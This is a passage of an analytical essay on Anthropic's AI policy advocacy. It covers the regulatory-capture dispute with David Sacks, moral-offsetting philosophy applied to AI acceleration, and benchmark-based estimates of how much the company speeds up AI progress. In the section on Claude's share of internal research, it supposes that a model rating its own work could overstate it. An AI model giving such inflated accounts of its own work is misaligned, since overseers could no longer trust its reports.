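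Some of Anthropic's lobbying serves its business interests. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour building data centres. That is a small sum for such a company, but developers train and run their models in data centres, so this advocacy helps speed up AI development. When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it read like business interests winning out over safety.

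The essay's theory is too strong if taken literally, because Anthropic has done things that a strict profit-maximiser wouldn't do. One LessWrong commenter made this point against Samuel, arguing that competition among AI companies is clearly not perfect enough to bankrupt every company that gives up some profit for safety.

Amodei offered a list of such sacrifices in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had published nine complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the exchange. Amodei's examples included supporting SB 53 when regulation was very unpopular, strict filters on biological questions, delaying the Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, which Amodei regarded as ordinary business.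 Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft bill, agreed that Amodei's examples were substantial sacrifices, but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will give up some money for safety, but most of the examples are decisions about its own products and customers. The policy reply needs cases in which Anthropic sought a law that would hurt its own interests. Supporting SB 53 lost it political goodwill, but the law largely required what Anthropic already did. Its support for export controls is a better example, although those controls also hold back Chinese rivals. This leaves a milder version of the lobbying objection, that Anthropic can advocate for safety only while its losses from doing so stay below some limit. Its stock market listing in November 2026 may lower that limit, since it now answers to public shareholders, even if its directors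 must also weigh the public benefit.

Groups that want frontier development to stop add an objection about credibility. Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI development. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he writes that company leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares doesn't claim to know whether that excuse works, but he insists that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

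He complains that Amodei doesn't talk like someone carrying out that duty. In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately.

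Soares's argument may explain why a racing company has trouble asking for a halt. When a man whose company is preparing its next model tells a senator that AI might kill everyone, the senator may reasonably conclude that he doesn't quite mean it. Still, a company can want a rule for everyone without stopping alone, just as a driver can sincerely favour a lower speed limit while keeping up with the traffic. Anthropic can also make its requests more believable by giving something up first. In an announcement quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, though a small one compared with the dangers he describes.

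### Whether the advocacy is regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He urged AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a regulated company shapes regulation for its own advantage. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

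In May 2025, Sacks said that losing control of superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). But he complained that Anthropic had hyped these worries beyond the evidence, and he suspected it had an agenda.

The suspected agenda depends on the fact that many costs of complying with a rule are about the same for a large company as for a small one, so they weigh more heavily on the small one. Anthropic already tests its models and employs people to write safety reports. If its warnings frightened the government into requiring such work from every AI developer, Anthropic could carry on much as before, while startups and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might struggle.

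Sacks thinks that requiring approval before release would make matters worse because models would have to wait in a queue. In August 2026 he called Amodei's proposals a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicted that China would win the race as a result.

Other investors share the suspicion. On the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "Complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Baker didn't name his sources, so his story deserves the same caution as Samin's reports of private meetings.

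Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, extends the charge to export controls, which he says could disadvantage competitors. He argues that Anthropic needs its models to stay closed and expensive, and that open-weight models and their champions, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are therefore its "worst nightmare". Nvidia makes the chips that Anthropic wants to keep out of China, and Stein-Perlman lists it among the companies that lobby against export controls. Nvidia would lose sales under those controls, but that is not evidence that Anthropic's motive is commercial.

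Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test models, and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. Hot Air further argues that the outside auditors would in effect be Anthropic's associates, because the AI safety movement has such close ties to the company through funding, friendship and marriage. A licensing scheme would certainly need rules on conflicts of interest, but the movement is much less obedient than Hot Air supposes. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement attacking the company. According to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, signatories included Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the leaders of the campaign group ControlAI.

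Amodei (2025) answered Sacks within days, without naming him, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He added that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He repeated that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard, and said the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

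The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because the startups that buy Claude aren't the ones that train rival models. The exemption is a much better answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush small companies. The rule it helped write spared those companies but applied to Anthropic itself, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year.

Amodei repeated the argument in August 2026, saying Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn, who sided with him on regulation, conceded that large firms probably find compliance easier, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

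The behaviour of the other big companies also counts against Sacks. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says many opponents called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies, and apparently kept doing so even after OpenAI, Meta and Google came out against it. Their opposition is strong evidence against a plot by the whole industry, but it doesn't rule out capture by Anthropic alone, since a company can gain from a rule that its largest rivals find harder to follow.

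Some people far from Sacks's politics accept part of his charge. According to 404 Media, many of the industry's most vocal critics would agree that frightening talk about AI helps the companies by making them seem more powerful and valuable. But 404 Media found the argument hard to take from Sacks because, in its view, working for the president gave him a better way to shape AI policy to suit his investments.

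### Too much regulation or too little

Sacks and Samin published their attacks within two months of each other, and their accounts of what Anthropic wants are incompatible. Sacks thought the company was the main force behind state regulation of AI, while Samin thought it had fought to keep such regulation weak.

People who want AI to advance more slowly and people who want it to advance faster both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement "MisAnthropic", according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. They could condemn a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", as Dossier quotes it, without resolving their disagreement, because a company might seek power through strict laws or lax ones. But the Center also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, which, if true, contradicts the idea that Anthropic wants the strictest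 rules it can get.

The two charges could be reconciled if Anthropic wanted rules that were light for itself and heavy for others. The Effective Altruism Forum essay predicts roughly that companies will favour constraints that suit their own abilities or stop smaller competitors from catching up. The amendments Anthropic requests are therefore more revealing than how often it supports regulation, because they show which companies the rules would burden.

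If Sacks is right, Anthropic is likely to ask for demanding duties that it can already meet, and to try to extend them to smaller developers and open-weight models. If Samin is right, it is likely to try to loosen its own duties, whoever else they cover. If Amodei means what he says, Anthropic would seek stricter duties for itself and exemptions for developers whose models pose little danger.

The record up to 2025 supports Samin's account better than Sacks's. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to replace enforcement before any harm with what it called a "deterrence model", in which developers would choose their own safety practices and share liability if poor ones contributed to a catastrophe. A company seeking regulatory capture had good reason to keep the stricter version of SB 1047 because, as one LessWrong commenter noted at the time, Anthropic was perhaps the best placed developer to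 comply with it and might have benefited from its competitors' difficulties. The revenue exemption in SB 53 is also evidence against capture, though it fits Samin's account and Amodei's equally well.

In 2026 Anthropic asked for compulsory tests and a power to block models, which looks more like what Sacks feared, but its proposal from that year still exempts smaller developers. If Anthropic now lobbied to lower the thresholds that exempt them, or to put open-weight models from small companies under the same approval process, that would be evidence for Sacks. Keeping the thresholds but bargaining away the power to block its own models would be evidence for Samin.

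Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and that the company was "not the limiting factor" in the bill's strength. Outsiders could check this against the amendments Anthropic sent to Sacramento in 2025. If those amendments would have placed heavier duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, Samin's account would be wrong about that bill. If they also kept the exemption for small companies, Sacks's account would be wrong about it too.

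## What advocacy would have to achieve to count as an offset

Samin, Sacks and Amodei disagree about what Anthropic asks lawmakers for, but even a complete record of its requests wouldn't settle whether its advocacy makes up for its contribution to AI capabilities. That also depends on how much good would be enough, and on whether doing good can make up for this kind of danger at all. Philosophers have asked similar questions about people who fly and then pay to offset their emissions.

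### Preventing a harm or making up for it

Suppose a woman flies from London to Thailand and pays an organisation to plant trees that will capture as much greenhouse gas as her flight emitted. The philosopher John Broome argued in 2012 that people who successfully offset all their emissions do no harm through those emissions, and so no injustice. If he is right, she has prevented the harm and has nothing to make up for.

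Most good deeds don't work this way. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* describes a man named Jeff who eats meat but gives an extra $200 a year to animal welfare charities, because he has calculated that the money prevents as much harm as his diet causes. Even if his calculation is right, he helps different animals from the ones he harms.

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson distinguish preventing a harm from making up for it afterwards, using the example of a man called Hiroki who drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he has prevented the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he has compensated her, but he has still wronged her. He could also donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF, but then he would be helping people other than Gemma. They conclude that, on most moral theories that don't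 judge acts purely by their results, only catching the brick makes dropping it permissible. Askell now works at Anthropic, according to Scene Wiki's *Amanda Askell*.

They also deny that planting trees is like catching the brick. Weather is chaotic, so emitting gas over the Atlantic in May and capturing it in the Congo Basin in June changes which storms occur decades later and whom they kill. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, answer a similar objection by looking at the risk each person faces beforehand. If somebody shakes the bag before a lottery that will pick one person to suffer a harm, a different person will probably be picked, but nobody's chances have changed.

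They illustrate this with two people whose motor boats release a toxin into a river, endangering the town downstream. Meg runs a machine in the same river that extracts as much toxin as her boat adds, so nobody in the town is more likely to fall ill. Greg runs his machine in a different river, which makes one town safer but leaves another in danger. It is hard to see how he could justify that to the people he endangers.

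The extra risk from faster AI falls on nearly everyone, and nobody can name its victims in advance. So if a law lowered that risk by as much as a company had raised it, the company would resemble Meg. John and colleagues would still object. They imagine a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians, then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Each civilian's risk may be back where it started, but she has plainly done wrong. The example is good, though some of its force comes from her intent to kill, which AI developers don't share.

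### What a safety law resembles

A law requiring every developer to test its models and withhold the dangerous ones would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it would be much closer to Meg's machine than to a gift to UNICEF. But it would lower that risk mainly by stopping other companies from acting dangerously, which Barry and Cullity treat differently from removing an existing danger.

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) asked when lowering a risk can make it permissible to have raised it. They accept offsetting emissions by planting trees, which takes greenhouse gas out of the atmosphere, but generally reject doing so by paying other people to emit less, for instance by supplying cleaner cooking stoves. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey retells the case behind this view. Ned plans a boat trip that would release enough toxin to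 cause one expected death from cancer. His neighbour pays him to stay at home, then takes an equally toxic trip himself. The river is no dirtier than if the neighbour had done nothing, but the neighbour seems to have acted wrongly.

Berkey doubts that this holds in general. If the neighbour could either extract the toxin for $100 or pay Ned $100 to cancel, it seems odd to permit only the first. But if no extractor exists, Berkey agrees that the neighbour acts wrongly. Nobody may go boating on such a river, and the neighbour can't use Ned's bad intentions to excuse a trip he takes for his own benefit.

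Frontier AI looks more like the river without an extractor, if Anthropic was right in 2023 that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. That weakens the argument that someone else would build it anyway, because if building it is wrong for everyone, a rival's willingness to build it doesn't by itself excuse Anthropic.

Anthropic could answer that it builds models to protect the public. Berkey accepts that defending someone against another person's wrongful plans can justify an otherwise wrong act, as when a bystander injures an attacker. But unlike the bystander, who gains nothing, Anthropic also makes money from its models. Anthropic could also point out that the laws it lobbies for would bind it too. To the extent that such a law makes Anthropic's own models safer, it resembles a filter on a factory's chimney, which John and colleagues do count as preventing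 harm, though a factory owner can fit a filter without waiting for a law.

### Four conditions

For Anthropic's advocacy to make up for its acceleration of AI, it would have to meet four conditions:

1. The benefit would not have come anyway.
2. The benefit is large enough.
3. It reduces the same risk, for the same people.
4. Anthropic could not have achieved it without causing the harm.

Askell (2016) illustrates the first condition in *Can we offset immorality?* with a broken promise. If I promise to come to your game but work late and miss it, taking you out to dinner doesn't make up for it if I was going to take you anyway. Barry and Cullity add that people get no credit for doing what they already owe. If the town has paid a boater to extract toxin from the river, he can't count that work against his own pollution. Under this rule, if Anthropic ever sounds the alarm as it promised in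 2023, it couldn't count the warning as an offset, because it already owed it.

How much good the advocacy would have to do is open to dispute. Foerster considers the rule that the good must at least equal the harm, and a stricter rule on which the moral reason for the good act must be perhaps two or three times as strong as the reason against the bad one. Anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it has grounds for preferring a stricter rule.

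The third condition makes the comparison both fairer and easier. *Moral Offsetting*, a post from the Uehiro Centre, notes that carbon offsets use a single measurable quantity, while it is hard to say what kind of donation would cancel a moral transgression, or how large it should be. AI risk has no unit like a tonne of carbon, but a law can at least address the danger being offset. A rule against helping people make biological weapons does little to stop AI systems from escaping their developers' control, and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI reduces neither danger.

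Philosophers disagree about how strictly an offset must benefit the same people who were harmed. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* argues that the claims of people we have wronged can give way when the same resources would do much more good elsewhere, especially if those people were already unjustly well off. But *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that meeting even some of our duties to particular people can give us stronger reason to offset than to support a more effective charity. Frontier AI endangers rich and poor alike, so Anthropic can't easily claim that its victims would be unjustly advantaged.

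Requiring that the benefit of Anthropic's advocacy depend on the harm contradicts the usual definition of offsetting. Foerster counts a good act as an offset only if the person could have done it without the bad one. He contrasts this with a rescue in which the only way to reach five people is to step on someone's foot. John and colleagues likewise suspect that when the harmful act makes the good one possible, the person is choosing the lesser evil rather than offsetting. On the policy reply, Anthropic has to build frontier models to be listened to on policy, which makes its case more like the rescue than an offset in this strict sense.

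A law counts in favour of building frontier models only to the extent that Anthropic's staff needed to build them to get it passed. Any part of the law they could have won while working at a nonprofit doesn't count.

### The sum and a worked example

The first two conditions can be put as an inequality. Advocacy for a law makes up for acceleration if:

**rise in the law's chance of passing × risk the law removes > months of speed-up × risk added per month**

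Risk here is the probability of a catastrophe, in percentage points. The left side is how much the company's lobbying lowers that probability on average, allowing for the chance that the law fails. The right side is how much the company raises it, assuming each month of speed-up leaves less time to prepare. If the company supports several laws, their benefits add up, but any protection it removes from a bill counts against it.

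All four quantities are hard to estimate, so these numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose Anthropic's support makes a law 5 percentage points more likely to pass, and the law would reduce risk by 2 percentage points. The expected benefit is 5 per cent of 2, or 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that Anthropic brings powerful AI forward by 2 months, and each month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, for a total of 0.2. The advocacy would then offset only half the harm.

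If Anthropic's support made the law 15 points more likely to pass, the benefit would be 0.3 point and the offset would succeed. At 10 points, the benefit would equal the harm. Under the stricter rules that Foerster mentions, the benefit would need to be 0.4 or 0.6 point, which would require a rise of 20 or 30 points.

The fourth condition can also change the result. If the same staff would have made the law 6 points more likely to pass while working for a nonprofit, then only 9 of the 15 points depend on building frontier models. The benefit falls to 0.18 point, which is slightly too little to count as an offset.

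### "It would have happened anyway"

Both sides of the inequality measure a difference from what would have happened without Anthropic, so there is no reason to discount good estimates again. But people usually start from cruder figures, giving a company full credit for a law it supported or full blame for a model it released. Then someone points out that the same thing would have happened without the company.

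That can be a fair point about either. The mistake is to raise it only about the side one wants to shrink. Suppose that the 0.1 and 0.2 point in the first example are crude figures of this kind, and that Anthropic is really responsible for only a quarter of each:

| What the sum discounts | Benefit of the law | Harm of the speed-up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.025 point | 0.05 point | Fails, as before |
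| The speed-up only | 0.1 point | 0.05 point | Seems to succeed |
| The law only | 0.025 point | 0.2 point | Fails by a factor of eight |

A defender of Anthropic who discounts only the speed-up reverses the verdict without any new evidence about the law. If a critic discounts only the law, the verdict is still right in this example, but the shortfall looks seven times as large as it is (0.175 points instead of 0.025).

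Karnofsky's argument depends on discounting the speed-up more than the law. That may be right, but justifying the discount for the speed-up requires evidence about rival developers, and justifying the one for the law requires separate evidence about legislatures.

### Risk without consent

Even if Anthropic's advocacy reduced risk by more than its capabilities work added, nobody asked the people who bear that risk whether they accept it. Most of them can't vote in California or in American federal elections, and many have never used Claude. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects the idea that only the net result matters morally, even for carbon emissions, where the numbers are much clearer.

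In Slate Star Codex's *Ethics Offsets*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests a test of imagined consent, which asks whether the people affected would prefer both the bad act and the good one, or neither. One of his examples is a meat eater who funds lobbying for cage-free eggs, and he thinks the average chicken, if it could think and vote, would prefer both. This is close to Anthropic's position, since the offset is lobbying and those affected have no say. But whoever wants to go ahead also decides what the others would have agreed to. People might also reasonably refuse a fair exchange because they don't think a private company should be making it for them.

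Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reply that the public hasn't consented to the other companies' risks either. If Anthropic stopped, people would still face those risks, perhaps without a law it would have helped pass. This is a good reply if the only question is how much danger people are in. It won't satisfy someone who thinks a company is more responsible for the risks it creates than for those it fails to prevent.

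It is also unclear how responsible Anthropic is for acceleration that works through its rivals. Byrne's *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them* imagines a man determined to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Before he starts, Annie secretly swaps the revolver for one with six chambers. Ben's chance of being shot rises from a half to two thirds, but if he dies, the man, not Annie, will have killed him. Anthropic could likewise say that a rival's model, not its own, might cause the catastrophe. Still, Ben has an obvious complaint against Annie, and the inequality counts the extra risk in full whichever company's model causes the harm.

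### Present risk and future laws

A developer can speed up AI this year, but the law meant to make up for it may take years to pass, and legislators can weaken it or a governor can veto it. Barry and Cullity say that we judge recklessness by the evidence a person should have had when they acted. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if the bullet hits nobody. So a developer needs good reason to expect the law at the time it speeds up AI, and can't justify the speed-up by pointing to a law that happened to pass later.

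A delay in offsetting doesn't always matter much. Barry and Cullity start from Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. That figure assumes the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years. If someone's offsets take effect a year late on average, about a thousandth of the harm remains, or four hours of life.

If the dangerous period of AI lasts only a few years, a law that arrives two years late might miss most of it. The philosopher Elson sees no injustice in emitting carbon and offsetting it if this shifts harms without increasing them, but *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) replies that the delay between emitting and offsetting can increase the risk. However, speeding up the arrival of powerful AI may create little danger until that AI exists, in which case a law passed before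 then could still be in time.

The consequentialist can account for all this by counting only the risk that remains when the law takes effect and multiplying it by the chance that the law passes. That deals with uncertainty in principle, but someone who wants to keep building has a strong motive to be optimistic about future laws, and nobody can check that optimism until the speed-up has already happened.

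### Offsets as a licence

If good deeds can make up for bad ones, a rich enough person could buy permission to do almost anything. Until 1567 the Catholic Church let sinners escape divine punishment by donating to it or doing good works. Alexander imagined a millionaire who commits a murder and gives $334,000 to global health charities, a hundred times the average cost of saving a life at the time. He couldn't find a fully satisfying reason why this was worse than doing neither.

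John and colleagues turned this worry into an argument. If a donation that helps other people can excuse some minor wrong, then a slightly bigger donation should be able to excuse a slightly worse wrong, because no important difference separates the two. After enough such steps, some donation excuses murder. To avoid that conclusion, one must either draw an arbitrary line somewhere or deny that such donations excuse even the minor wrong. John and colleagues deny it, so on their view a wrongdoer may well have a duty to donate afterwards but has still done wrong. If the same goes for Anthropic, it should lobby for good laws, but doing so doesn't make it permissible to build frontier models.

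Some philosophers are more lenient. According to the abstract of a 2022 talk in the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar*, people needn't restructure their whole lives to minimise the harm they do, and this makes room for a kind of moral offsetting. That argument is more plausible for someone who drives to work than for a company whose founders set it up to build the technology they feared.

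Consequentialists have their own reason to reject most offsets. Askell points out that someone who does wrong and then makes up for it could usually have done the good deed without the wrong, which would have been better. Jeff could give the $200 and not eat meat. This objection doesn't apply to Anthropic if lawmakers would have ignored it without its frontier models.

Askell also lists three replies that a consequentialist could make to the worry about licence. First, the worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and making up for it is the best option. Second, it damages society if people come to accept that anyone may do wrong as long as they make up for it. Third, people who think this way tend to do more harm over their lives than people who just try to be good. She finds these replies compelling enough to rule out offsetting anything but trivial wrongs, but is troubled that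 they all depend on how the world happens to be. All three apply to companies too. If Anthropic's example persuaded other developers that they could race ahead as long as they also hired lobbyists, the resulting harm would belong on the right-hand side of the inequality.

Alexander answered her in Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), arguing that people can offset acts that merely make the world worse, but not acts that break the shared rules a community relies on. The owner of a power plant can offset a million tons of carbon, but nobody can offset spitting in a stranger's face by paying to prevent spitting elsewhere. By this test Anthropic may be able to offset its contribution, because society has no settled rule against building frontier AI. But Alexander noticed a problem with offsetting meat-eating that applies here too. If campaigners are trying to establish a rule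 against something, people who keep doing it make that harder, and offsetting the direct harm doesn't make up for this.

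## How much Anthropic adds to AI progress, and its calls to slow down

### The early assurances about the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early backers expected it to speed up AI progress very little, because they understood that it would not release its best models. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, discussed the company's plans at length with Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best" ones, and would wait for a competitor to go first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had the same impression. According to Samin, so did Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was another early investor.

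Amodei had argued for something similar at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted OpenAI to make its language models bigger as fast as possible but delay releasing them. Holding models back should limit acceleration, because competitors have less reason to hurry when nobody is selling a better product than theirs.

Anthropic's first models fit this policy. Gwern observed that Claude 2, released in July 2023, was substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said pushed the frontier.

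A LessWrong commenter raised this with several employees at a social event and was told that holding back "was never an explicit commitment". The employees thought the company might have been generally trying to do so a couple of years earlier. The commenter listed possible explanations, from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying to them. The commenter considered even an innocent misunderstanding serious, given how much money the company was raising to build a dangerous technology.

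The evidence is people's memories of private conversations, and Moskovitz's own comment about this is no longer online. Both sides could be right if Amodei described a plan and his listeners took it for a promise. Still, three people came away with much the same idea, so it is unlikely that they all misheard him. Samin argues that if the plan changed, Anthropic should have said so openly.

### Counting the days until a rival caught up

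The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to estimate how far Anthropic has moved the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a model's scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one number. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but it allows comparisons between models released years apart.

Suppose that without Anthropic every other company would have released exactly the same models on the same dates. Then each Claude model that set a record brought that level of capability forward by the number of days until a rival matched it:

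| Claude model | Release date | Score | Margin over previous record | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | No record | Already behind | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 86 |

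All four rival models came from OpenAI, counting GPT-5.2 Pro, which had scored very slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The figures come from Epoch AI's table of 2 September 2026, except those for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing the next day and Epoch scored at 167. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus a few days before its release in March, so its lead was really a little under 40 days. The table predates Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

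Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-6 Astra, a Claude model held the record for 210 of 917 days, less than a quarter of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median model led for only about seven weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 led for quite a long time by that standard.

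Claude Fable 5's 86-day lead depends on small differences in score, though. Epoch recalculates all its scores when it adds data, so the scores of old models can change too. In June it gave Fable 5 a score of 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 160, as the news site ProPakistani reported. But another edition of Epoch's figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, which would eliminate Fable 5's lead. The latest table gives Fable 5 an uncertainty range of more than six points, so a margin of 0.8 points proves little. Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

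The days also can't be added up to get a total speed-up. If rivals' release dates didn't depend on Anthropic, then each time a rival overtook Claude, the frontier returned to where it would have been without Anthropic. Anthropic would have made better models available up to three months early, with no lasting effect on the frontier. In the inequality for an offset, the speed-up would then be between zero and three months.

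A lead of the same length represents more progress now than it did in 2024. Epoch found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. Models without this ability had advanced by 6 points a year. At those rates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84-day lead amounted to about 1.4 points of progress, while Claude Fable 5's 86-day lead amounted to about 3.3.

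### What the count leaves out

Rivals can change their release dates. If OpenAI hurries out a model because Claude has taken the lead, Anthropic has sped up the field both with its own model and by hastening OpenAI's. But Claude's lead is then shorter, so the count shows a smaller effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026 that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which suggests that the companies watch each other closely, although it could be a coincidence.

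The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a Race to the Top on safety, and that this encourages other companies to join both races. He thinks this isn't worth it if Anthropic's own safety standards are inadequate. Amodei concedes in a note to the same essay that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. So Anthropic can't use the good example it sets to justify all the acceleration that comes from being in front, since it could set much of that example from second place.

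Anthropic also adds to AI progress by bringing money into the field. Its revenue, about $7 billion a year in October 2025, had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted by Reuters. It then raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the largest stock market listing in history. Anthropic can spend that money on chips and researchers, and its success shows other investors that frontier models can make money. If Anthropic hadn't existed, some of the $81.3 billion would presumably have gone to OpenAI or Google, but probably not all of it would have gone into AI.

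Anthropic also sells coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. AI researchers outside the company can use them to build and test their own ideas. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 helped its engineers move software between systems in cases that would otherwise have been infeasible. The company lowered the price when it released the model. If such tools help another developer finish a model a month early, the gain appears in the index as the other developer's progress.

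Public release dates can also lag well behind what companies have built. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, was struck by the wide gap that Amodei's September essay revealed between the models customers can use and those running in the research labs. A company could reach a new level of capability long before Epoch has a model to score.

All these omissions make the count too low, but it is a lower bound only if we ignore where the staff would otherwise have worked. Karnofsky argues that rivals would hire much of the talent, so the count may also be too high. Even a company that led for 86 days might have added nothing if the same people would have produced an equally good model elsewhere by the same date.

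### How much of its research Claude does

Anthropic's use of Claude to build the next Claude could matter much more than its time at the top of a ranking. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company said Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November, Anthropic put the share of code written by AI under engineers' supervision at over 90 per cent, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*.

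Writing code is only part of research, and in September Anthropic published a broader measure. It estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. The rise is so steep that it would still be large after correcting for moderate errors, but a model that overrates its own work could inflate the August figure.

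These figures describe who does the work, which could still be going at the same speed. For instance, faster coding won't help researchers much if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

On 5 November, METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached the more worrying conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to interview staff and review internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was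 "hard to say exactly how much". He also relayed METR's view that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further by default.

Epoch's scores for released models show a smaller change. Anthropic's best score rose by about 14 points a year between June 2024 and May 2025, and by 18 to 19 points a year from then until June 2026, an increase of about a third in the rate. Uncertainty in the scores could account for some of the difference, and METR saw models that Epoch couldn't. METR's estimate also comes from an outside group and is more recent than Anthropic's own finding, so it deserves more weight, although Anthropic redacted a lot of the evidence behind it.

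McCandlish said that details of what was causing the speed-up were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." This shows that Anthropic tries to limit how much it speeds up its rivals. It also suggests that Anthropic knows something about going faster that its rivals don't.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

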